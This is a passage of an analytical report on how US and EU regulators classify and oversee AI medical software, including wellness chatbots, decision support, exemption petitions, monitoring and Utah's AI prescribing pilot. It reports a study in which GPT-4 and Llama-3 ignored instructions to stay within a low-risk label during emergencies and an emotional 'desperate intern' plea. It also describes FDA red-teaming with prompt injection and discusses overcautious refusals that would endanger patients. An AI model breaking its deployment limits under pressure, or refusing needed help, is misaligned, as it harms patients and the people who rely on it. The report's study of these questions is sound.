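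To qualify, a product must be marketed only with wellness claims, such as help with stress, sleep, weight, fitness or mental acuity. The claims can mention a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease, and only if that link is generally accepted. One of FDA's examples is software marketed as tracking sleep, work and exercise, which may help a person live well with anxiety. A claim that the same program helps treat an anxiety disorder would disqualify it.

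The product must also be low-risk. FDA considers a product low-risk if it does not pierce the skin, is not implanted, and does not involve an intervention or technology, such as a laser or radiation, that could endanger people without specific controls. All of FDA's examples of products that fail this test are physical, including sunlamps, implants and a brain stimulator. A chatbot that talks with people about stress clearly meets the first two criteria, but it could still tell someone to stop taking an antidepressant. The third criterion is broad enough that FDA could fail the chatbot because of that danger, but makers have little reason to expect this from FDA's examples.

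FDA looks beyond the label and does not count a product as a wellness product if its advertising, interface or functionality includes treatment guidance or prompts for specific clinical action. Hardly any chatbot built on a general-purpose model would qualify if "functionality" covers anything a user can get the model to produce, but a stress chatbot could qualify easily if the term covers only what the maker designed. The passage also bars references to specific diseases, which FDA permits elsewhere in the same document, and it follows a discussion of sensors that estimate things like blood pressure. It was therefore probably written with wristbands in mind, and it is unclear how well it would screen out chatbots.

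A disclaimer is an even easier way to avoid medical status. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose language models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. If one answer in 10,000 misled someone about an emergency, which is purely an assumption, there would be 4,000 such answers a day.

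By Innolitics' account of FDA's discussion paper, the agency would judge how strongly an output directs someone's actions by its substance, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy would rank low on FDA's proposed risk scale, and advice on whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain would rank high, although both are only information. FDA might rank products for patients higher than similar ones for doctors, since patients can't check the answers. The agency would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. These ideas have no legal force, and FDA states in the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not address whether the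 law allows the approaches it discusses.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose comes from everything the provider writes about it, including sales materials and technical documentation. If the provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended, particularly when the system can perform them and people can be expected to try. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. So a company that advertises an assistant "for every task in your HR department" could not avoid high-risk status by adding a clause that prohibits ranking job applicants.

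The draft is much less effective against a provider who writes a narrow description and sticks to it. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, but providers of systems consistently labelled low-risk do not have to, even if the misuse is common.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, is a real example of this dispute. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, call it an unregulated medical device. They argue that its intended use includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms, whatever the company says, and that it has no real safeguards against the many other uses people are likely to find for it. They want FDA to intervene. Martin was a student fellow at a Harvard health law center and Peile was a law student, and their argument is a legal one, not a ruling. They show that a health chatbot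 can reach the public without review, but not that this one has injured anyone.

There is some evidence that health chatbots in general perform poorly. Science News mentions studies in which chatbots made ethical mistakes when people used them as therapists, and quotes Scott Lucas of ECRI, who considers it unsafe to rely solely on a commercial language model in clinical use. The example of a stress chatbot that stays in the wellness track while giving advice about antidepressants is hypothetical, though FDA's rules leave the possibility open.

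### Software that supports a professional

The Cures Act also excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide what to do. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised on January 6 and corrected on January 29, explains the four criteria. All of them must hold:

1. The software does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
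2. It works with medical information of the kind that doctors discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that gives recommendations to patients fails the third criterion and is a device, although FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce the rules for it. The radiology tool may not be a device while it only rewrites reports, but it becomes one once it recommends a treatment, regardless of how it is labeled.

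FDA reads the third criterion as requiring more than one option, because a single answer looks like a directive. The agency kept this reading in 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), but it now declines to enforce device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington points out that FDA did not explain how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate. The change was abrupt, as FDA had defended some of its stricter positions as recently as January 2025, when it denied a petition against them, according to National Law Review.

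The FDA illustrates the new policy with pairs of similar functions. It would regulate only the second function in each pair. The last column shows how a doctor could get from one to the other with a general-purpose model.

| FDA would not enforce device rules | FDA would regulate | What the doctor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting them for the next 24 hours | "In the next 24 hours" |
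| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury | A mention of yesterday's car accident |
| Drafting a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyzing the image as well | The image |
| Estimating the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care | The latest monitor readings |

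The maker of an application built on a general-purpose model has to anticipate the things in the second column and block them, whereas a conventional program could do them only if its maker had programmed it to.

The fourth criterion ought to keep many of these products from qualifying for exemption. FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, what data they used and what their clinical studies found, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA would still regulate it as a device, because the maker tells doctors too little about the data and does not tell them which inputs the program considered or which variables drove each recommendation.

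Few makers of wrapped applications could meet that standard, since they may know little about how someone else trained the model. The model can explain its recommendation fluently, but the explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. A tool that finds the relevant practice guideline and displays the passage next to the patient's details has a much better case. FDA also thinks that no software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, is stronger when people have no time to think.

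The maker applies the criteria to its own product and submits nothing. Unlike a provider claiming the EU exemption, it does not have to register the product. The secretary of health can bring excluded software back under device law, after public comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That finding requires evidence, but makers of excluded software have no duty under device law to report harm.

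### Testing whether models obey the rules

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions alone can keep a model within the decision-support exclusion. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that each was a support tool in a doctor's office and lacked FDA authorization. They therefore instructed each model to support professionals without directing them, and not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

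The researchers then asked the models for advice in five specialties. Each conversation began with a question about preventive care, moved on to an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or an opioid overdose), and ended with a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each conversation five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the whole experiment with 48 examples from FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

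| Share of responses that broke the rules | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models followed the rules on routine questions but often broke them in emergencies, and the 48 examples did not change the overall emergency rate. GPT-4 broke the rules without being tricked, and did so less often after the intern's plea than before it. Although the recorded rate for preventive care was zero, Llama-3 first displayed advice that broke the rules in four responses, then quickly replaced it with a refusal. A filter seems to have acted only after a doctor could have read the advice.

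Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which seems too generous. Their examples show Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

Other suggestions were plainly good, such as epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone for an overdose, both of which bystanders can give. A model that withheld them would have stayed within its label and endangered the patient. FDA seems to have noticed this problem, because its discussion paper would count excessive refusal as a failure, along with straying out of scope. Strict adherence to a low-risk label is therefore a poor goal for a product that people will use in emergencies. Regulators would do better to accept that the product will get such questions and test how well it handles them.

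The experiment was small, with only 25 responses per model. If those responses were independent, Llama-3's 52% would be compatible with a true rate from about a third to 70%, but five repeats of the same scenario are not fully independent. The researchers tested two 2024 models in ordinary chat windows, so the results apply to instructions alone, not to a finished product with its own filters and interface. Newer models may follow such instructions better. The emergency answers would still fall outside the exemption under FDA's 2026 revision, which removed urgency from the agency's reading of the third criterion but kept it in the fourth.

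FDA's discussion paper describes a more realistic test, in which evaluators would examine the final product as people will use it, not the model alone. They would try to get it to act outside its intended scope with hostile prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA does not discuss how makers should define the design requirements they would use to set a passing score.

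As another remedy, Weissman and colleagues suggest authorizing some models for general decision support instead of pretending that each has one narrow use. They concede that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of a product with so broad a purpose.

### One function split among several products

US law excludes software from medical device regulation function by function. If a product contains both excluded and regulated functions, the FDA assesses the safety and effectiveness of the regulated ones. This makes sense for a hospital system that both prints appointment lists and calculates insulin doses, but it lets a chain of products do something that would need review if one product did it alone.

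A program that reads a chest CT scan and suggests treatment is a device because it analyzes an image. But two companies could split the work. One could sell a cleared program that marks lung nodules and records their number and size in the patient's file. The other could sell a language-model tool that reads the file and lists treatment options for the doctor. FDA counts summaries of a cleared detection program's output as ordinary medical information, so the language-model tool could qualify for the exclusion if it met the other criteria.

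The FDA would have reviewed the detection of nodules, but not the step from nodules to treatment or how the two products work together. If each product is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right only 81% of the time. If the first product misses a nodule, the second may also proceed as if the lung were healthy.

Many such chains arise for ordinary reasons, since hospitals buy software from many suppliers, and a doctor who checks each result can catch errors between the steps. FDA also expects a cleared device's results to count as medical information only when they are used in line with its labeling, which rules out some combinations. But its guidance has no rule for assessing functions from different companies together, whereas the Commission's draft treats AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system.

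The split becomes more dangerous if an AI agent runs the chain and the doctor sees only the result. Such a product should fail the fourth criterion, because the doctor can't review steps he or she never sees. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* proposes a more visible line. An assistant that finds passages and drafts text for a person to sign is a documentation tool. Once it enters discrete data into the patient's record or proposes orders that the hospital's software can carry out, it looks like a medical device. An inspector could check this from the assistant's permissions, without determining what its maker intended.

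### Replacing the model after classification

If a product's category depends on its intended purpose, its maker can replace the model inside it without changing the category, as long as the label stays the same. Sometimes the maker does not choose the replacement. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that outside models may affect when a product refuses a request, what content it allows and which version of the model it runs. The company selling the product may have little access to information about this.

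Models' safety behavior changes between versions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that models' answers included medical disclaimers less often between 2022 and 2025, using test material that included 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays. If the maker of a wellness app had relied on the model to warn users that it was not a doctor, an update could have removed the warnings even though the maker had changed neither the app nor its description. Such warnings may not protect people much, but an update could also remove refusals to discuss drug doses.

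What the law requires after a replacement depends on the product's status in the US:

| Status before the replacement | When the new model would require a submission to FDA |
|---|---|
| Cleared through 510(k) | If the change is significant, unless FDA has already approved a plan for it |
| Exempt from 510(k) | If the intended use, or the fundamental technology, now differs from others of the device type |
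| Excluded decision support | Only if the software no longer meets all four criteria and FDA enforces the rules |
| Wellness product | Only if its claims or risks take it outside the wellness policy and FDA requires review of that type |

The limits on exempt devices offer some protection. If the maker of an exempt program replaced a fixed dictionary with a language model, FDA could reasonably call that a fundamentally different technology, like a laser in place of a blade, and require a 510(k). Replacing one language model with a newer one is harder to catch, because both are the same kind of technology even if the product behaves quite differently. Inspectors could more easily check compliance with a flat ban on algorithms, like the one FDA proposed for exempt stethoscopes.

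The limits do not help with software that was never a device, or with wellness products that the FDA has chosen not to examine. Their makers have probably not run any test that would show whether a new model has changed a product's legal status.

The FDA has asked the industry how to handle changes that a model's developer makes and the device maker does not control. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* recommends that hospitals manage model updates much as they do their lists of approved drugs, with new tests and a recorded approval for each version. A hospital may have the staff to do this, but a patient using a phone app does not.

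### Actual use, liability and duties on model developers

Defenders of the present rules can reply that a maker's label does not bind regulators. Martin and Peile make this argument about ChatGPT Health, and FDA's wellness policy supports it, since the agency also looks at advertising and functionality. FDA can act, for example, if a company's advertisements for a "stress coach" show people asking about panic disorder.

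Actual use is a less workable test when the company has done nothing to encourage it. ChatGPT gets 40 million health questions a day, which would exceed almost any threshold for medical use, and OpenAI cannot stop people from asking them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges FDA not to use the word "device" for software that falls outside the legal definition. The Chamber represents developers of general-purpose models as well as device makers, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of that definition, but the statute does depend on intent. A product marketed for health is easier to bring under device law than a general assistant that people happen to ask about their health. In either case, regulators need to know what people ask and what answers they get. The company has records of this, but nobody requires the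 maker of a wellness product to share them.

Lawsuits could hold makers accountable even when FDA does not. A chatbot also leaves better evidence than most diagnostic software, because the conversation may record the bad advice. However, there is a dispute over who should be responsible. Groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their comments were among the hundreds that FDA received from patients, providers and companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

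Rogers's work on reclassified devices gives some reason to rely on liability, but mainly for larger firms. A startup that builds on someone else's model may have too little money to compensate anyone, and the model's developer, which could pay, may cite its terms of use as a defense.

Requirements for developers of general-purpose models could affect many products at once. If a developer makes its model better at recognizing an emergency, applications built on it may improve too, including ones no regulator has reviewed. The EU AI Act requires these developers to document their models for companies that build on them. In the US, FDA has floated a voluntary version, in which a developer would give the agency a confidential file on its model. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, safeguards, and commitments to announce updates.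 Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions if the developer agreed.

FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. The file would not authorize a model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product works. The file would be most useful when a maker's submission to FDA refers to it. The maker of an exempt wrapped application sends no submission, so FDA might never connect the file to the product.

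## Whether monitoring after release can replace review before it

The FDA sees little of an exempt AI product before release, so it has to learn about most faults afterward. Harrison.ai's October 2025 petition would have exempted many new radiology software products from review in return for more monitoring once hospitals were using them.

### What Harrison.ai proposed

According to FDA's notice of the petition, a maker's earlier clearance would have qualified only related products for the exemption. Triage software would have required an earlier clearance for triage software. For the other three types, which detect or diagnose disease, a clearance for any one of the three would have been enough. A company with a clearance for a program that marks spots on chest X-rays could therefore have released one that scores breast lesions for cancer without any reviewer seeing the new program's test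 results.

Existing duties would have stayed in force, including the performance tests that FDA's rules require for each device type. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), the petition would have added four more. Makers would have had to:

- monitor the product's performance under a plan they wrote themselves;
- let hospitals export the software's results;
- make the instructions available inside the program;
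- sell only to sites that train their staff on the device and identify which users can interpret the images without it.

Harrison.ai, an Australian company, argued that US review was keeping useful software from patients. In its petition, which Carey summarizes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company said that makers often cut their products down to a few narrow tasks for the US market. After the petition was denied, Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that radiologists in Sydney or London can use tools that detect hundreds of findings, while its own nine US clearances cover 13. It also cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033.

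Radiology AI devices authorized in 2024 took a median of 146 days from submission to FDA decision, Almarie and colleagues found. Harrison.ai complained more about the studies than about the wait, particularly studies in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. A product that looks for 100 findings needs enough confirmed cases of each, and some are rare. According to the petition, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, an exemption would let makers choose less burdensome tests, such as one study covering many findings.

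This argument deserves some weight, because a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed for lack of software is also harmed, and no recall or adverse-event report will record that harm. But the argument mainly supports accepting different tests, since FDA could accept a study of many findings and still review the results before the product goes on sale.

### Supporters and opponents

Two other makers of radiology AI, Lunit and Quibim, supported the petition. Lunit said repeating the 510(k) process for every small update or new type of lesion "provides diminishing returns for safety" when the maker is experienced. Quibim wanted safeguards, including mandatory transparency and user training. It also said the current rules give US doctors tools for isolated tasks, even though radiologists look at the whole image.

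Another vendor, RevealDx, asked FDA to reject the petition entirely because nobody had established that monitoring works for these products. RevealDx had received a clearance that month and might have been able to use the exemption itself, which makes its opposition more persuasive. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, said FDA's review "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms that could harm patients". The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging also objected.

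The petition drew more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, according to Carey. The consultancy Innolitics sorted 20 of them and found six in support, six opposed and eight that would support an exemption under stricter conditions. The tally of supporters and opponents therefore depends on how one counts the conditional comments.

RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption, though it agreed that rules written for unchanging devices suit AI poorly. It reported that many radiology practices find AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients, and it called the systems for monitoring such products underdeveloped. On this view, the petition would have removed a working check before monitoring was ready to replace it.

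The American College of Radiology offered FDA a list of conditions in case it granted the petition. Its worry about "strategically flexible interpretations" covered more than the choice of product code. A company could also seek a clearance for an easy product solely to unlock the exemption, then release a harder one without review. To prevent this, the college would have required the earlier clearance to match the new product in three respects:

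- **Device type.** A clearance for detection software would not exempt diagnostic software.
- **Technology.** A clearance for a narrow model would not exempt a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless that product performed a similar narrow task.
- **Medical context.** A clearance for flat chest X-rays would not exempt software for three-dimensional chest CT, though experience with chest CT could count toward abdominal CT.

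The condition on technology would address the weakness of categories based on intended purpose, because FDA can check what kind of model a product uses. The last condition is more doubtful, because RSNA's point that success with one product does not guarantee it with the next could also apply to chest and abdominal CT.

### FDA's reasons for refusing

FDA refused Harrison.ai's request on April 1, 2026, 19 days before the law would have treated its silence as consent. In its 16-page letter, FDA first argued that clearing one product does not show that the maker's methods would suit a different product, or that the maker would use those methods again. It said Harrison.ai had provided no evidence for either assumption.

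The agency also objected to treating detection and diagnosis as interchangeable. A detection program has to find suspicious spots that nobody has pointed out, while a diagnostic program may score a spot the doctor has already selected. A maker could test detection well and still have little idea how to test diagnosis.

FDA's most concrete evidence was that every submission it eventually cleared under the product code mentioned earlier had first gone on hold. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* interprets these holds as a sign that FDA's evidence requirements "merit a closer look".

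The holds alone could support either side. Reviewers may have found serious gaps every time, or they may demand evidence that even competent makers cannot predict. FDA could show which by publishing what happened during the holds. Review probably prevented harm if makers fixed their software or withdrew a claim that new tests contradicted, but probably not if they only reformatted a table. Harrison.ai itself wants FDA to track how often makers drop findings from a product in response to reviewers. That would be useful to both sides, as long as FDA also recorded whether the software had performed badly on those findings or the maker could not afford the study.

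FDA's other two objections, described earlier, were that radiologists often cannot see the software's errors and that the agency would have no way to evaluate makers' monitoring plans. To partly address the second, the American College of Radiology proposed that makers put their test evidence in confidential files that FDA could open without an inspection, and publish summaries of their monitoring plans and results. Having FDA staff read every file before sale would amount to premarket review, but if they read none, a bad plan would remain in place until something went wrong.

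Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency argued that the exemption would not serve the public interest and that the law did not allow it. The two arguments probably overlap, because the statute permits an exemption only when a 510(k) is unnecessary to assure safety and effectiveness.

Two later FDA decisions weaken the claim that ordinary review shuts out newer technology. In September 2026, DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance for foundation-model software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). One clearance does not show how many findings a maker had to leave out or what the studies cost. In November, FDA gave Harrison.ai a Breakthrough designation for software that drafts whole radiology reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai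 Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation does not permit the company to sell the software, which FDA has not cleared.

### How quickly monitoring could find a fault

The American College of Radiology would have allowed makers to sell exempt software only to sites that join an independent national registry, which would compare the software's performance at each site with national figures. The college would benefit from this requirement because it runs such a registry, Assess-AI, but the statistical case for pooling data is strong.

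The mammography software in the earlier example marks 90% of cancers before an update and 80% after it. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a registry would need about 70 confirmed cancers to have a better than three-in-four chance of detecting the drop. A clinic that sees 10 women with cancer each year would need seven years to collect that many. Twenty such clinics together could do it in about four months.

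A larger registry would speed up detection only up to a point. A thousand clinics would see 70 women with cancer in less than three days, but nobody would yet know about the tumors that both the software and the radiologist had missed. Some of those would be found only at the next screening, a year or more later. By then the update would have left about 1,000 additional cancers unmarked.

Running the new version on stored scans with confirmed diagnoses could reveal the same drop before any patient was exposed to it. The main advantage of review before sale is that officials can require a test whose answers are already known. Monitoring is better at finding faults that depend on a particular hospital's scanners, patients or staff, which a test set may not represent. A regulator that relies on only one of them will miss some faults that the other would have caught.

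Reports from users could fill some gaps if filing them were easier. The college says a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the correct finding in the radiology report and moves on. It proposes a reporting channel separate from MAUDE, and RSNA wants vendors and users to report unexpected performance directly to FDA.

### Changes approved in advance

FDA suggested that Harrison.ai could achieve some of its aims with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker describes future changes to a device, FDA approves them along with the device, and the maker can later carry them out without another submission. The power to approve such plans comes from a law known as FDORA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for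 three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, tests and the results that the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

If a new version fails its tests and the maker releases it anyway, selling the device generally becomes illegal. The law also requires a maker that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version that FDA originally reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan.

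*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how a plan worked for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. An update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one dataset, so the software could not score well by recognizing patients from training. They also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one in particular groups of patients.

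A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) catches updates that make a product less accurate. It cannot correct a wrong exemption, because FDA approves plans only as part of a submission, which makers of exempt products do not file. It is useful because it removes one of the better arguments for exemption, the burden of filing again for every routine update. Harrison.ai replied that PCCPs do not address its main complaint, that FDA still expects the same kind of evidence for each added finding. That is true, but an exemption would solve the problem by letting the maker judge its own evidence.

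Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorized from 2023 through 2025 (5.4%) had one. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%).

The public records are hard to reconcile. Almarie's team counted 15 radiology devices with predetermined change control plans in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 through April 2026, but 22 of those were cleared in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for all other years, including 2024. For nine of the 34, FDA's database did not match the device's summary. The study also found that the public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or specify what drop in performance would trigger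 retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals cannot check.

Under a similar provision in the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that changes substantially needs a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A definition such as "retraining to improve accuracy" could cover almost any new version.

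Makers may also use another AI model to score candidate updates and choose among them. If the scoring model has the same weaknesses as the product, it can select a worse version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for validating such scoring models, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any change they select.

### Clearances that expire

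A 510(k) clearance has no expiry date. If clearances were time-limited, the maker would lose permission to sell after, say, three years unless it submitted data on how the product had performed in use. An exemption could lapse in the same way. This would shift the burden of proof from FDA, which now needs evidence of a problem before it acts against a product, to the maker, which would need evidence that the product works.

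A rule requiring monitoring after release is aimed at products that passed a test before sale but perform worse in practice, and at exempt products whose faults nobody reports. Many products may fit one of these descriptions. Of 1,059 cleared radiology AI devices, only three had a registered trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, which describes research by Abulibdeh and colleagues. Even after years of sales, most makers could say little about whether their software helps patients.

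There seems to be no direct evidence on whether expiring clearances would make AI devices safer. As described earlier, studies that FDA required for recalled heart devices had reporting delays, which suggests that a deadline might need consequences for missing it.

The rule could also remove good products. A program for a rare disease might be used on too few patients in three years to provide enough evidence, and a hospital that relied on a program would have to stop using it if the maker missed the deadline. Tying the deadline to the number of patients would be fairer, though a maker with weak sales could then postpone it indefinitely. A regulator could combine the two, with an early deadline for widely used products and a later one for the rest.

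The American College of Radiology proposed a milder version, in which FDA would periodically reconsider the whole exemption and rescind it if necessary. Each maker would have less paperwork, but the approach would work only if FDA collected data on exempt products between reviews.

### Audits and public registration

Random audits would supply some of that data. Officials would test randomly chosen exempt products, whether or not anyone had complained. In the earlier hypothetical, the exempt track held 900 type A applications, 9 of them harmful. An audit of 100 would find one harmful application on average, and none about a third of the time. Audits of this size would remove few harmful products, but they would let officials estimate how many there are without relying on users to notice errors.

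Targeted audits find more harmful applications than random ones. If officials instead tested the 100 type A applications built on a general-purpose model, they could catch 7 of the 9 harmful ones, assuming that the tests reveal every fault. They would learn nothing about the other 800, so a regulator would want some random audits too. The American College of Radiology recommended both kinds, but for auditing makers' monitoring activities, not their software. Checking monitoring records is cheaper than testing software, but less likely to expose a fault that the monitoring missed.

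The college also wanted makers to briefly justify their choice of product code when they list a device, and FDA to verify it. This takes little work and could catch products listed in the wrong category, whether by mistake or on purpose, but it would not catch a bad product that was listed correctly.

Public registration lets competitors, researchers and buyers look for errors as well. The listing that makers of exempt devices already file with FDA contains little information about performance. For cleared devices, the public relies mainly on 510(k) summaries, which an exemption would eliminate. The college proposed replacing them with public "model cards" that describe each product's performance and limitations.

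A register is useful only if its entries are accurate and contain the information people need. The mismatched records for nine of the 34 change plans show that even products FDA has reviewed can have unreliable entries. FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Each entry gives only the decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code, and not the number of uses or the underlying model.

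The evidence for audits and registration consists mostly of proposals. Nobody appears to have measured how many wrongly exempted AI products either would identify. The FDA could run a fairly simple trial by auditing a random sample of one exempt software type and comparing the faults it found with those already in MAUDE.

### Counts of use and notice of model changes

Harrison.ai says it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no reported serious incidents or field safety corrective actions. This is more informative than the absence of reports that HHS relied on in 2021, because it includes the number of uses. But if people reported only one in 1,000 serious incidents, there could still have been up to about 3,000 by the formula given earlier, or one in every 5,300 studies. If they reported one in 100, there could have been up to about 300.

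Software can count its own uses at almost no cost, so regulators could require makers to submit separate counts for each product and version. A combined total of 16 million uses could include a new program with only 10,000, and the older products' good record would not show whether the new one is safe. Counts could also reveal a wrong exemption, for instance if an application sold for a small administrative task was handling millions of medical questions. But regulators would still need information on errors, because the share of incidents that people report is unknown.

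Notice of model changes addresses a different mistake, relying on evidence about a version that people no longer use. FDA's study of recalls from the 1990s found that changes made after release had introduced most of the software faults. RSNA wants vendors to publish a detailed version history and keep old versions available, so that a radiology practice can run the same scans through the old and new versions and compare the results.

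Makers with approved change plans give some notice of changes, though often in a form that is easy to miss. Of the devices with a notification plan in Dabek's study, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, while only 33% used a message in the interface and 30% used direct written notice to customers. A radiologist who has used a program for two years has little reason to reread its instructions. FDA also expects makers to state on the label that a device has a change plan and that its performance may change, MedTech Dive reports.

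When an application wraps another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer must tell the application's maker when the model changes, and the maker must then test its product and tell users. A register listing the model and version inside each product would let officials find every application affected by a faulty update, including exempt ones that nobody had reviewed. Notices of model changes would not show which products had become dangerous, but they would help officials choose which to audit.

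### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a gradual alternative, in which doctors check an AI less as it treats more patients. A pilot that began on October 5, 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

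The table gives the chance of at least one harmful prescription among a given number of patients, assuming that each patient faces the same independent risk.

| True rate of harm | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | First 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

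The first stage is long enough to expose a system that often makes serious mistakes. If the physician finds no harmful prescription among 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. An AI that harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of harming none of those 500, and it would harm about 100 people if it went on to treat 100,000.

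Even the 0.6% limit is optimistic, because a physician can stop a bad prescription during the first stage, and only the next 400 patients show what happens when the AI acts alone. If physician review finds no harmful prescriptions among those 400, the upper limit on the rate of harmful prescriptions is 0.75%. If the reviewing physician notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 1.5%. A physician who reads the file the next day may also see nothing wrong with a treatment that causes a severe rash three weeks later.

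The weekly sample would take a long time to reveal a rare problem. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, it would take about 3,000 checks, or nearly three years, for an error that affects one in 1,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. If the company replaced the model during that time, the earlier checks would be weak evidence about the new one, and it would make sense to start again from the first patient.

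These thresholds may be adequate for acne creams, because a short list of skin treatments limits the harm from a wrong choice. They would be far too low for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, so the state has reason to base the number of patients reviewed on the worst harm a drug can cause.
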